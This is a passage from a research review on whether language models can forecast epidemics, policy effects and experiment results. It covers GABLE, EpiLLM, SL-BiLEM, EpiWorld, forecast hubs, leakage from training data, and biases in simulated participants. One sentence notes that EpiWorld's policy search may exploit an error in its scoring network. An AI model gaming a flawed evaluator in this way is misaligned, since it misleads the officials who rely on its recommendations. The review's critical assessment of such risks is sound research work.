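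Adding the passage about location did change the epidemic, whichever country it named. The passage discussed crowding and exposure to infection but not trust in government, social pressure or attitudes to rules. The model may therefore be insensitive to national differences, or the prompt may have directed it toward crowding instead of culture. To find out which, researchers could give the agents measured levels of trust from each country and compare their choices with those of people playing the same game in that country.

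## Can models forecast an epidemic under different control measures?

A government facing an epidemic may want to know how many people will need hospital care over the next month, how many will need it if a planned lockdown goes ahead, and how many admissions the lockdown would prevent. Researchers can check either forecast of admissions once the month is over, but they can't check the number prevented in the same way, because nobody can observe the same country without the lockdown. They now use language models to make all three estimates, usually in a system that also contains a conventional epidemic model.

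### From contacts to hospital admissions

A compartmental model divides a population into groups, or compartments, by stage of infection and calculates how many people move between them each day. A common version has four groups: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious and recovered. The number of new infections on a given day is roughly

infectious people × contacts per person × share of contacts who are susceptible × chance of infection per contact

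Suppose 1,000 people are infectious, each meets 10 others a day, 80% of the people they meet are susceptible, and each meeting with a susceptible person has a 5% chance of passing on the virus. That gives 400 new infections a day. If restrictions cut contacts to 4 a day, the number falls to 160. The newly infected people infect others in turn, so the difference grows with every round of transmission.

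GABLE, the system that Mao and colleagues built for COVID-19 in France, uses a more detailed model of this type. It separates children, adolescents, adults and people aged 65 or over, and the contact matrix sets how often each age group meets every other. Older people are much more likely to become seriously ill. For the original strain, the model assumes that 9.6% of infections in the oldest group become severe enough to need hospital care, compared with 1.1% among younger adults.

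In this model, people who need hospital care are admitted about ten days after infection on average. Most of next week's admissions therefore come from people who are already infected, whatever the government does today. A change in the rules affects forecasts more from the second week onward.

### The weighted interval score

Epidemic forecasters usually give a median, which the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, along with several ranges. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines these into one number, and lower is better:

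WIS = [½|y − m| + sum over all ranges of (½α × width + miss)] / (K + ½)

Here y is the outcome, m is the median and K is the number of ranges. For each range, α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside it, so α is 0.2 for an 80% range. The miss is how far outside the range the outcome fell, or zero if it fell inside.

The table scores two forecasts with the same median of 1,000 admissions and a single 80% range.

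| Forecast range | WIS if 1,020 people are admitted | WIS if 1,500 people are admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 950 to 1,050 | 13 | 473 |
| 800 to 1,300 | 40 | 333 |

The narrow range scores better when the outcome is close to the median and worse when it is far away. Forecasters therefore can't improve their scores just by making every range very wide or very narrow. The score is in the units of the outcome, and it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

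### GABLE's forecasts for autumn 2020

GABLE starts with contact diaries that 650 French people filled in before the pandemic. One of them, a 45-year-old, met eight people on an ordinary day: two at home, two at work, two in shops or other public places, one on public transport and one during leisure. The prompt combines this diary with the current restrictions, how long they have been in force and the state of the epidemic. If the language model predicts that only the two contacts at home and one at work would still happen, the person's contacts fall from eight to three.

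The prompt also includes the assumptions that compliance is never perfect and that people grow tired of long restrictions. The language model has to estimate how much these matter in each case, but it doesn't have to come up with them.

Mao and colleagues also rescaled each contact matrix so that the epidemic model matched recorded hospital admissions. With GPT-4o mini, the median weekly correction raised transmission 59% above the level implied by the simulated contacts. Matching past totals after this kind of correction is weak evidence that a model has the right contacts. Even a fixed matrix from before the pandemic came within about 2% of total admissions, although it overestimated admissions of younger adults by 24%.

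Forecasting is a harder test. Mao and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to forecast weekly admissions up to four weeks ahead from each of 13 consecutive weeks, from the week of 14 September to the week of 7 December 2020. They assumed that restrictions would stay as they were on the forecast date.

| Method | Average WIS |
|---|---|
| GABLE with GPT-4o mini | 1,298 |
| Same epidemic model, with contacts estimated from mobility data | 2,443 |
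| Three statistical methods | 3,047 to 4,148 |

GABLE's 95% ranges contained 96.2% of the outcomes. For forecasts one week ahead, it scored 782, almost identical to the best statistical method's 781, perhaps because most of those admissions came from existing infections. From the second week onward, its score was 46% to 54% lower than the mobility-based version's (lower is better).

However, the mobility-based version was at a disadvantage because it kept contacts at their most recent level for all four weeks, while GABLE updated them as simulated admissions changed and accounted for school holidays. A simple rule that reduced contacts whenever admissions rose might have captured some of the same gain. Earlier epidemic models have used similar rules, linking contact rates to infection levels or perceived risk. Mao and colleagues did not compare GABLE's forecasts with those from a model using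 such a rule, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required a language model.

GABLE's largest errors came in forecasts from the weeks of 12 and 26 October, shortly before the effects of France's second national lockdown appeared. These forecasts had no information about the coming restrictions, so their simulated contacts were 51% and 38% higher than GABLE's later estimates for the same weeks, and they overestimated admissions. The language model may still have correctly judged how people would behave without new restrictions.

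The choice of language model could also affect the forecasts. In Mao and colleagues' reconstruction of the second lockdown, average daily contacts ranged from 3.98 to 5.83 across GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 mini. Rescaling to match admissions would remove some of this difference, but not differences in which age groups meet each other. All three models may also have been trained on text about the 2020 epidemic.

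### Forecasting directly from text or movement data

Some systems have the language model forecast the epidemic without a compartmental model. According to BioTechniques' *AI tool for forecasting infectious disease risk*, earlier forecasting methods worked well in stable conditions but had more trouble when new variants and policies appeared. *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* (Du, Zhao et al., 2025) introduced PandemicLLM, which turns forecasting into a text-reasoning problem so that its inputs can include written policies and data on which variants are spreading.

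Including a policy in the prompt doesn't make the model's output a forecast of that policy's effect. Because of confounding, a model trained on past epidemics could associate a new lockdown with more admissions. An official who replaced "no restrictions" with "strict lockdown" in the prompt to see the lockdown's effect could therefore be misled.

*EpiLLM* (Gong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) converts daily cases and movement between regions into numerical inputs that a language model can process like pieces of text. It uses no policy text. The researchers leave the language model unchanged and train only small components that translate its inputs and outputs. The system predicts how people will move between regions, then uses that prediction to forecast new cases up to 14 days ahead.

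Gong and colleagues tested EpiLLM on COVID-19 data from England, France, Italy and Spain, and report that it outperformed existing methods. They chose cases and movement as inputs because information on policies and variants can be scarce or confidential. With these inputs, a new restriction can affect the forecast only after it has changed cases or movement. To compare two untried restrictions with EpiLLM, an official would first have to work out how each would change movement.

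### Forecasts submitted in real time

The most reliable tests require forecasters to submit their predictions before the outcome is known. In the United States, forecast hubs collect weekly predictions from many research teams in a common format. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates hubs for respiratory diseases and publishes an ensemble that combines the teams' forecasts. The ensemble is a hard benchmark to beat. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that the flu ensemble ranked among the top forecasts every year.

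Google researchers have competed against these ensembles with forecasting programs written by a language model. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün et al., 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes and revises many programs, and a search procedure builds on those that score best on past data. The finished program makes the forecasts, so this tests how well the model can build a forecaster rather than how well it can judge an epidemic itself.

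Aygün and colleagues first tested the system on the 2024–25 COVID-19 season after it had ended. The system's average WIS for hospital admissions across 52 states and territories was 25.9, compared with 29.1 for the CDC ensemble, an 11% improvement. These scores can't be compared with GABLE's because they cover much smaller populations than GABLE's do.

The improvement came from the Google system's use of corrected data, whereas the CDC ensemble had used the figures available at the time. Hospitals often report admissions late, so health agencies revise recent figures for weeks afterwards. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, grouped the forecasts by how much the latest figure later changed. Where the revision was 1% or less, the two methods were equally accurate. Where it was more than 25%, the Google system's score was 31% lower.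 Nine of the 1,430 combinations of place and week accounted for 20% of its apparent advantage.

GABLE's test may also have been easier than forecasting in autumn 2020 would have been, because Mao and colleagues used admissions data corrected for reporting delays. But they gave the same data to all the methods they compared, so this is less likely to explain GABLE's lead.

A revised Google system then competed in real time during the 2025–26 season. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) combined several of the system's programs into an ensemble for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The ensemble consistently matched or outperformed the CDC ensembles, and Bracher and Funk report that it topped the leaderboards for all three diseases. This is much stronger evidence than the 2024–25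 result, because the forecasts were made before corrected data existed.

Martinson and colleagues also report success in forecasting RSV with little past data. This is encouraging for new outbreaks, where past data is also scarce, but RSV is a familiar disease and forecasters would know less about a new virus.

These results don't show how well the system would forecast through a lockdown. Hub forecasts cover a short period. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* describes state forecasts for the current week and the next two. The 2025–26 season also had no lockdowns comparable to those of 2020. A system could forecast an ordinary winter very well without learning how contacts change when a government closes workplaces.

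### Forecasts with the policy included

Adding the policies that France went on to adopt might improve GABLE's forecasts, which were too high in October 2020. Mao and colleagues tested this for the same 13 starting weeks, still without giving GABLE any later hospital data.

When the prompt included the actual policies, the average error was 2.8% of admissions one week ahead and 21.7% four weeks ahead. The forecasts also followed the main turns of the autumn wave, rising before the lockdown and falling after it. Mao and colleagues did not report scores for other methods given the same policy information, so it is hard to say whether a simpler model could match the 21.7% error.

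The policy information made a large difference around the lockdown. For the week of 23 November, the 26 October forecast with no change in policy was higher than the one that included the lockdown by 131 admissions for every 100 people actually admitted.

The four-week-ahead forecasts with known policies were on average 12.2% too low, so GABLE tended to predict too large a fall in admissions under the policies France adopted. A hospital planning around those forecasts could have prepared too few beds.

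In a real epidemic, someone also has to turn announcements into data that a model can use. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *SL-BiLEM*, give a language model only this job. It reads documents and extracts each policy's date, strictness and affected groups. A compartmental model then multiplies the baseline transmission rate by factors for policy, media coverage and voluntary caution:

transmission = baseline × policy factor × media factor × caution factor

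Each factor lies between 0 and 1. If the policy factor is 0.6 and the other two are 0.9 and 0.8, transmission falls to 43% of the baseline. A health department can therefore easily see which assumption produces a forecast, and correct the language model's reading of a policy if it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues compared the policies the language model extracted with human annotations of 50 documents. Forecast error was 14% higher with the language model's version than with the human version, 43% higher with rules based on fixed patterns in the text, and 116% higher with no policy information. The language model was especially useful for judging how strict a policy was from its wording.

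The system forecast real outbreaks well, but the tests were small. It had lower errors than seven other methods for COVID-19 on the *Diamond Princess* cruise ship and for influenza at a British boarding school, each with only 14 days of data. For COVID-19 in Illinois schools, it came second with an average error of 7.12 cases, compared with 6.93 for a much simpler model in which people become more careful once cases pass a threshold.

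Wang and colleagues also tested the models on a policy stricter than any in the training data. The models learned from a period with only mild measures, then forecast through a sudden lockdown. SL-BiLEM's error rose by 53%, compared with 1,142% for a neural network that looked only for patterns in past data. A basic compartmental model with a one-time drop in transmission also did fairly well, with an increase of 120%. Much of the protection against large errors under unfamiliar policies thus seems to come from the epidemic equations, which a forecaster can use without a language model.

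### Policies that France did not adopt

GABLE can also simulate policies that France could have chosen. Mao and colleagues ran alternatives starting in either the week of 26 October, just before the national lockdown restricted contacts, or the week of 23 November, just before the government began to relax it. The table compares each alternative with GABLE's simulation of what France did.

| Alternative policy | Change in contacts | Change in admissions over four weeks |
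|---|---|---|
| October: keep the existing rules | +41.4% | +45.8% |
| October: strictest measures | −17.2% | −14.0% |
| November: keep the existing rules | −10.8% | −9.6% |
| November: start relaxing one week later | −2.9% | −5.3% |
| November: close schools | −15.9% | −11.4% |
| November: strictest measures | −27.0% | −22.7% |

The results are plausible, and they show that GABLE responds to the content of a policy as well as its overall strictness. Closing schools and delaying the relaxation by a week had the same average score on the Oxford strictness index, but closing schools reduced contacts much more. It cut adolescents' contacts by 45.3%, but those of people aged 65 or over by only 2.4%.

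GABLE may overstate the benefit of closing schools, even though its results are plausible. The language model can remove contacts from a person's diary but can't add new ones. When schools close, teenagers may meet in parks or at each other's homes, and grandparents may look after young children. GABLE leaves out these new contacts, including those between children and the age group most likely to need hospital care.

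Across the ten alternative scenarios, changes in contacts had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in admissions. This is little evidence of accuracy, because the epidemic equations make infections depend on contacts. The correlation would probably be high even if the language model had badly misjudged how people would respond to each policy.

Mao and colleagues also chose the two dates because the simulated effects of the policy changes were largest there. The predicted 45.8% increase without a tighter lockdown is therefore not typical of the 13 starting weeks. The largest of several estimates also tends to be an overestimate.

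The accurate forecasts under France's actual policies give some support to these scenarios, but Mao and colleagues acknowledge that these forecasts don't confirm the size of any individual effect. At the October starting point, GABLE underestimated four-week admissions by 9.7% under the actual policies. That error would cancel out when scenarios are compared if it affected them all equally, but an error in predicting how people respond to a particular rule would remain, because it would affect only the scenarios that include that rule.

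Simulated epidemics offer a partial solution because researchers can run the same epidemic with and without a policy. Wang and colleagues created 27 such tests using a simulation of individual people, which works differently from SL-BiLEM's own equations. They scored each estimate as

effect accuracy = 1 − |estimated effect − true effect| / |true effect|

with a minimum of zero. If a lockdown truly prevents 1,000 infections and the model estimates 870, its accuracy is 0.87. SL-BiLEM scored at least 0.85 in all 27 tests, so its estimates were within 15% of the true effects.

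This shows that the method can recover an effect when its assumptions are close enough to how the simulated people behave, but real people may behave differently. SL-BiLEM assumes that caution stays the same or increases as perceived risk rises, so it would model pandemic fatigue poorly, in which people become less careful even though the danger has not fallen. Its estimates also depend heavily on the baseline transmission rate, which is uncertain early in an outbreak. Changing that rate by 20% changed the estimated effects by up to 114%, but the ranking of policies stayed the same in 95% of these checks.

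### Systems that recommend measures

Several newer systems also have a language model choose the policy. In *EpiWorld*, Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict how an epidemic would develop under different measures. A language model proposes measures for each American state, and the neural network simulates the results. The system stores lessons from these simulations, such as when earlier action would have helped, and uses them in later proposals.

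In simulations of the Omicron wave, EpiWorld's recommendations reduced hospitalizations over eight weeks by 59.3% compared with the measures states had actually taken. The best competing system reduced them by 37.5%. But the neural network that scored the recommendations was trained on real data in which governments responded to rising infections, so it could have treated rising infections as an effect of a policy rather than its cause. A system that searches for the policy with the best score may exploit that error.

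Memon and colleagues used a second simulator to check their results for a different, simulated COVID-19 epidemic. The six methods kept the same ranking, and EpiWorld's reduction in hospitalizations was slightly larger, at 25.5% instead of 22.0%. However, the second simulator had also produced the neural network's training data, so agreement was likely. No equivalent check was possible for the Omicron result.

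EpiWorld's lessons also did not help in a different kind of epidemic. Lessons from Omicron, when additional restrictions achieved relatively little, made results 12.1% worse in a simulated first wave in which nobody was immune, and the system responded too weakly. This is a serious problem for a new pandemic, because the only available lessons would come from earlier ones. The benefit of lessons also varied between language models. In the simulated COVID-19 epidemic, lessons reduced hospitalizations by a further 30% with GPT-4o but only 1% with GPT-5.

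In *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) assigned a language model agent to each American state. The agents shared information and decided when travelers from other states could arrive. If 80,000 people would normally come from a neighboring state over eight weeks, an agent could admit fewer in the first weeks and more later, but the total had to stay at 80,000.

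In simulations using data from April to December 2020, the agents' policies reduced infections by 39% and deaths by 27% across the simulated states. These are large reductions for a policy that only changes when people travel. The virus was already spreading within the states by then, so the result depends on how many infections travelers cause in the simulator. It also assumes that travelers would follow the weekly limits. Shi and colleagues could test part of this by checking whether their simulator correctly predicts the differences in outcomes between states that restricted travel and similar states that did not.

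## Had the models already read the results?

GPT-4 might forecast an experiment's results accurately because it had learned how people respond to messages, or because those results were in its training data. The second possibility is called leakage, and a little of it can make a model look much better at forecasting than it is. Suppose a model's forecasts of new results would have a correlation of 0.50 with the measured effects. If the model can reproduce one in five results exactly, and its other forecasts are sensibly scaled, the correlation across all the results rises to 0.63.

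Leakage can also be indirect. A model's training data may not include any paper on French hospital admissions in autumn 2020, but probably include years of news about the lockdown and what happened next. A trial's results can also reach a model through a seminar abstract or a newspaper interview long before the paper comes out.

### What a fair test requires

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) states that a test shows how well a model will predict outcomes it has not seen only if there is no leakage between the model's training data and the test sample. More exactly, the condition compares the share of the test sample that the model has read with the share it has read of the wider set of texts that the sample represents. Suppose a model has read 20% of all the relevant texts but 60% of those in the test, and its average error is 1 on texts it has read and 5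 on the others. The test will show an average error of 2.6, while the true average across all the relevant texts is 4.2.

A test can meet this condition even if the model has read some of the texts. If a researcher draws papers at random from a fixed collection, the model will on average have read the same share inside and outside the sample, so the test correctly measures accuracy on that collection. But a government wants forecasts for interventions that nobody has tried, and no model can have read those results, so a test for this purpose should include only results that were absent from the training data. Ludwig and colleagues suggest using documents that appeared after the model was finished, or confidential documents that never became public.

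Telling a model to ignore what it has read does not work. Ludwig and colleagues asked GPT-4o to complete 10,000 descriptions of bills from the US Congress, given the first half of each. It reproduced 344 exactly, and still reproduced 330 when they told it to disregard anything after the date of each bill. With 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, the same kind of instruction raised the number of exact copies from 60 to 73. These counts are a minimum, because a model can benefit from a text that it can't reproduce exactly.

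However, reading a text does not guarantee a good forecast. GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the House 91.2% of the time and the Senate 92.5%. Because so few bills pass, always predicting failure would have been correct more often: 92.6% of the time for the House and 94.0% for the Senate.

### Comparing studies from before and after the cutoff

One way to check for leakage is to compare a model's accuracy on studies that could have been in its training data with its accuracy on studies that could not. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.74 with the effects in published survey experiments and at 0.90 with those in unpublished ones. Leakage alone would produce a higher correlation for the published experiments. The later *Nature* version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), also notes that many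 studies in its archive came out after GPT-4's training cutoff.

The correlation of 0.90 for unpublished studies is good evidence that GPT-4 could forecast experiments it had not read about. The lower correlation for published studies, 0.74, doesn't rule out that leakage raised it, because the two groups may differ in other ways. GPT-4 could make errors of the same size in both groups and still produce this gap if the effects in the unpublished studies varied about 1.9 times as widely as those in the published ones. Journals may also prefer surprising findings, which are harder to predict.

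By contrast, in the food study by Kaiser and colleagues, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo was less accurate on unpublished effects. Leakage could explain this, but so could chance, since the study included only 12 unpublished effects.

Comparing models with different training cutoffs on the same studies is more informative, and Vivalt's economics test allows this for papers released from May 2026 onward. Claude Opus 4.6, whose training data ended in August 2025, had a mean squared error only about 6% higher than GPT-6 Astra, whose cutoff was eight months later. If early disclosures of results had helped much, GPT-6 Astra should have had a larger advantage, especially since it is also a newer model.

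The oldest model tested, GPT-5.1, has a stated cutoff of September 2024, at least 19 months before any of these papers came out. Its error was still 25% lower than that of the no-effect forecast, which is hard to attribute to leaked results. GPT-5.1 did worse than the newer models, which could be because it was less capable or because fewer results had leaked by 2024.

### Searching for earlier disclosures

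A study's results can become public before its paper does, so in addition to checking release dates, Vivalt ran a second search for findings in companion papers, conference programs, seminar abstracts, authors' websites and the media. If any result from a study had appeared early, Vivalt excluded the whole paper.

This search found several leaks that a check of release dates would have missed. A preprint had already reported the results of one of the treatments in a trial of mentoring for childbirth providers. Seminar abstracts revealed findings about union support and a video game meant to encourage environmentally friendly behavior. Vivalt also excluded a study of risk scores in child protection because one of its authors had told the media about similar findings, possibly from a different study.

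As a third check, Vivalt asked the models to report any results they recalled. They reported none for the 39 papers that had passed the earlier checks, but recalled some from excluded papers. Asking can therefore detect some leaks, though a model may use information without reporting it.

Vivalt also tested what would happen if some leaks had escaped all three checks. Leaked papers should be among those a model forecasts best, so Vivalt removed each model's best-forecast papers one at a time, up to half of the sample. Every model still did better than a forecast based on the average effect in the other remaining papers. The test is demanding because it also removes papers that the models forecast well without leakage.

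By a rough calculation, about 10 of the 21 papers would have to have leaked for leakage to explain GPT-6 Astra's results. This assumes that the model made no error on the leaked papers, that those papers had effects of ordinary size, and that its error on the other papers equaled that of the no-effect forecast.

The main remaining weakness is that the cutoff dates come from the companies. Ludwig and colleagues warn that companies don't disclose the training data of closed models such as GPT and Claude, and may keep training them after release. They cite research in which GPT-4o's answers to the same prompts changed from month to month without any announced update. GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff was April 30, 2026, and its test began with papers from May, so even a small error in that date could mean the model had already read some of the results. GPT-5.1's cutoff would have to be wrong by more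 than a year for that to happen.

Results can also leak through the prompt. Researchers sometimes revise a registered plan after seeing their data, and the revised version may emphasize the outcomes that changed. Vivalt found no main results in the plans given to the models, but could not rule out such revisions.

### Searching the training data

OLMo 2's training data is public, so researchers can check directly whether it includes a study. Batistoni and colleagues searched it for exact passages from the papers on their two vaccination trials, and for the papers' identifiers and datasets. They found matches in 19 of 66 searches for the Swedish trial and in none of 82 for the Ghanaian trial, whose paper came out later.

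OLMo 2 did not reproduce the Swedish results even though the paper was in its training data. The two versions of the model predicted that the payment would raise vaccination by 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points (pp), while the paper reported an increase of about 4.2 pp. One possible reason is that a single paper is a tiny part of the training data. Another is that the model was prompted to answer yes or no as one participant, which may not have led it to use what it had learned about the trial as a whole.

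Finding a study in the training data is therefore not enough to show that it improved the forecasts, and good forecasts alone do not show leakage. GPT-4o predicted an effect of 4.2 pp for the Swedish payment, which is closer to the published estimate than to the 4.7 pp measured in the part of the sample used for scoring. This is weak evidence of leakage, because the 0.5 pp difference is much smaller than the sampling error. GPT-4o also predicted that the social-impact prompt would raise vaccination by 5.7 pp, when the measured effect was 0.1 pp. If it had been copying the paper, it would probably have done better on that treatment too.

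OLMo 2's forecasts for Ghana are the least likely in the study to reflect results the models had already read, and they show no clear skill. The root-mean-square error was 7.6 pp for the smaller model and 44.5 pp for the larger one, compared with 10.2 pp for the no-effect forecast. Sampling noise could easily produce the smaller model's advantage. The search detects only exact text, so it could still have missed a news story that described the trial in other words.

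### Using a model from before the pandemic

A model whose training data end before an event can't have learned how the event turned out. For this reason, *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) studied political disagreement about COVID-19 using the original GPT-3, whose training text ends in October 2019, shortly before the virus emerged.

Each prompt began with a statement by either a strong liberal who had voted for Hillary Clinton or a strong conservative who had voted for Donald Trump. It then mentioned the COVID-19 pandemic and a controversy about one of 49 issues, such as mask mandates or school closures. GPT-3 completed the speaker's opinion. The researchers used 179 wordings for each side and ran every prompt 500 times, which produced 179,000 answers. A second model scored each answer on, for example, whether it was closer in meaning to "good idea" or "bad idea".

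In 84% of cases, simulated liberals and conservatives differed in the same direction as real ones did in surveys. The prompt's mention of controversy may have made the two sides differ more, but GPT-3 could not have learned from it which side would favor masks. The direction was also far from obvious in 2019, because Republicans had been more worried than Democrats about Ebola in 2014, and psychologists had linked conservatism to fear of threats and contamination.

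GPT-3 wrongly predicted that conservatives would be more afraid of the virus than liberals and more willing to require proof of vaccination on planes and in restaurants. When Kozlowski and colleagues asked for reasons, simulated conservatives often described the virus as a foreign weapon, while simulated liberals were more likely to say that the government and scientists would keep people safe. A model trained on accounts of what happened would probably not have made these mistakes, so they are further evidence that GPT-3 was not repeating known results.

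The 84% is less impressive as a measure of forecasting skill. Many of the issues overlap, such as imposing a mask mandate and ending one, so they amount to far fewer than 49 independent tests. The score also doesn't reflect the size of the differences, and these are differences between partisans rather than treatment effects. A health department could know that liberals support a mask mandate more than conservatives do without knowing how many more people would wear masks because of it.

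An earlier study, *Out of One, Many* (2022), compared GPT-3 with American election surveys, including one from 2020, the year after its training data ended. The model's predicted vote shares were close to the real ones, with a slight bias against Joe Biden. This was probably an easier test than the pandemic, since most people vote for the same party from one election to the next.

Researchers can't easily repeat this approach with a stronger model. The most capable models have recent training data, and building a new one from old text is expensive. Web pages also often carry the wrong date, as Kozlowski and colleagues point out, so text labeled 2019 may contain information from later years.

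### Epidemics replayed with hindsight

Most epidemic studies, including the tests of GABLE in France and the simulations of people in Beijing and the United Arab Emirates, use models trained well after the events they simulate. Koaik and colleagues' prompts about the Emirates included a date, which could have helped Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite draw on text about that stage of the pandemic.

A model's training data may include later hospital data even when the prompt leaves them out. Ludwig and colleagues cite a test in which researchers asked Llama 2 to predict future risks from transcripts of company earnings calls held from September to November 2019. It mentioned COVID-19 in more than 25% of cases, although nobody on those calls could have known about it.

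One error in GABLE's forecasts suggests that hindsight had a limited influence. In late October 2020, before the prompt included the second lockdown, the system predicted too many contacts and hospital admissions. If its language model, GPT-4o mini, had relied heavily on text about the lockdown, it would probably have predicted fewer contacts. Hindsight is a bigger concern for the forecasts that included the lockdown, because a description of the rules could lead the model to reproduce what it had learned about how French people responded to them.

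Whether this information counts as leakage depends on the purpose of the test. A model used in the next pandemic will also have been trained on text about COVID-19, and general lessons, such as that people grow tired of restrictions, could legitimately improve its forecasts. But its training data won't include how the new epidemic ends. When a model is tested on events from 2020, its training data includes both the general lessons and the outcome, so its accuracy probably overstates how well it would forecast a new outbreak.

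Researchers could check for some of this leakage by asking the model for France's weekly hospital admissions in autumn 2020 without giving it any data. Accurate answers would show that the outcome was in its training data, though wrong answers would not rule this out. They could also change the country and dates in the prompt. But Ludwig and colleagues caution that it is unclear how much hiding such details helps, and the model might still identify the French lockdown from a description of the rules.

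### Which results pass the strictest test?

The strictest test is to submit a forecast before the outcome exists. Among the forecasts discussed here, only those from Google's system for the 2025–26 respiratory season clearly pass. But they don't test whether a model can predict a policy's effect.

The strongest evidence on treatment effects comes from Vivalt's economics papers and the unpublished survey experiments that GPT-4 forecast. Both rely on companies' stated cutoff dates instead of forecasts registered in advance. Even so, leakage probably doesn't explain most of the models' accuracy, particularly in Vivalt's test, where a model with a much earlier cutoff also beat the no-effect forecast.

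The evidence is much weaker for health behavior and epidemic restrictions. OLMo 2's forecasts for the Ghanaian vaccination trial pass a strict check for leakage but show no clear skill. GPT-3's forecasts about COVID-19 also pass, but only for the direction of political differences. No published forecast of how much a lockdown, school closure or mask rule would change infections has passed a comparable check.

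## In which directions do the forecasts err?

Averaging forecasts does not remove an error that runs in the same direction in all of them, but researchers can correct the error if they know its direction and size and it repeats across studies. The climate experiment that Li and Ji simulated is especially informative because it measured the effects of the same messages on both beliefs and behavior.

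### Inferring behavior from beliefs

The experiment randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to a control group or one of 11 interventions. Some gave information, such as how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Others described what other people were doing, or asked participants to imagine the future and write a letter about it. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and how many trees (up to eight) participants earned by doing online work. Li and Ji put all three outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100.

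GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku simulated each participant from a profile that included age, education, possessions and politics. Overall, their error was 1.07 times that of two simple regressions when predicting individual answers, but 2.10 times when predicting treatment effects. The table shows these errors by outcome, in points.

| Outcome | Answers, regressions | Answers, language models | Effects, regressions | Effects, language models |
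|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 15.3 to 15.4 | 16.0 to 18.0 | 3.0 | 6.5 to 12.5 |
| Policy support | 13.9 to 14.1 | 15.2 to 17.2 | 2.9 | 3.3 to 6.5 |
| Tree planting | 39.7 to 41.5 | 40.7 to 43.2 | 7.0 to 7.2 | 8.4 to 16.4 |

It's unclear how hard the regressions were to beat, because Li and Ji describe them in two ways. In their methods section, they describe a separate regression for each intervention, fitted to people who had received it. Those regressions would have been trained on the same effects they were predicting, an advantage no real forecaster has. In a note to their results, they instead describe regressions that pooled all the participants and used only demographic traits. Such a regression doesn't include who received a message, so it would predict effects near zero. If the note is correct, the language models did about twice as badly as a forecast of no effect.

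Some of the error comes from sampling noise, because each country had only about 80 people per condition on average. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, even a perfect forecast of a country's true effect would miss the measured one by about 3 points, which is roughly the regressions' entire error on belief. Without the noise, the language models would probably compare worse with the regressions than the ratio of 2.10 suggests.

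Researchers who have no measured effects may choose a prompt by how closely its simulated answers match real ones. Li and Ji tried this using only the control group and chose two prompts. One added the answers of six similar participants from the same country and condition. It gave the most lifelike answers but mostly made the effect forecasts less accurate. Claude 3 Haiku's error on tree planting, for example, rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The other prompt had the model first reason about the person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation. It reduced the effect errors in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome but didn't consistently make the answers more realistic.

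Two other climate experiments gave similar results. In both, the reasoning prompt produced the least realistic answers but the smallest errors in the predicted effects. One experiment tested ways to resist climate disinformation on 5,948 people in 12 countries. The average error in the predicted effects was 4.3 points with the reasoning prompt, 19.3 with examples and 26.5 with the plain prompt. The other tested messages about the scientific consensus on 14,837 people in 27 countries. Its errors ranged only from 2.9 to 3.2 points across prompts, and the language models did about as well as the regressions.

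Li and Ji attribute part of the error to how closely the model ties action to belief. The correlation between belief in climate change and tree planting was only 0.11 among real participants. Among participants simulated by GPT-4o mini, it was 0.39 with the plain prompt, 0.49 with examples and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt. Li and Ji asked about belief and action in separate prompts, so the model was not simply matching an earlier answer. It seems to predict behavior from attitudes. In forecasts for a health campaign, a message that changes only beliefs could therefore appear to change behavior too.

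But this link can't be the main cause of the errors, because the reasoning prompt produced the strongest link and the smallest errors. Li and Ji also prompted the model to infer views and behavior separately, which made its tree-planting forecasts 2.3 to 3.4 points worse for all three interventions they tested. When they told it that behavior often changes less than views, one forecast improved by 2.1 points, another barely changed and the third worsened by 8.1. The model also seems to lack information about how each intervention changes behavior, and a general warning about attitudes can't supply that.

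A test with rewritten messages supports the same conclusion. Li and Ji wrote three new versions of each of the same three interventions. One paraphrased the original, one removed its persuasive content and one reversed its message. The reversed consensus message attributed climate change to natural cycles instead of mainly to human activity. This change reduced GPT-4o mini's overestimate of the effect on belief by 4.5 points and on policy support by 3.7 points.

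Paraphrasing the message changed the error for tree planting by −0.4 points, removing its persuasive content changed it by +3.5, and reversing that content changed it by −1.3. If the model's forecasts of behavior depended on the argument, reversing it should have changed them most. The test shows that the forecasts were incoherent, but it can't measure their accuracy because no real participants read the rewritten messages.

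The models also did better on messages about social norms than on exercises that asked people to imagine their own future. The text of a norm message contains most of what a participant learns from it, while the effect of an exercise such as writing a letter depends on what the participant thinks about while writing, which the model has no access to. Counseling and training programs could be hard to simulate for the same reason.

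### Too large, too small or about right?

Simulated survey experiments tend to exaggerate effects. Ashokkumar and her co-authors found this throughout their archive, and in the 2024 version they had to multiply GPT-4's forecasts by 0.56 to correct for this. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that models could predict whether an effect existed and its direction, but not reliably its size. In that experiment, people rated the accuracy of political headlines with or without feedback from an AI system.

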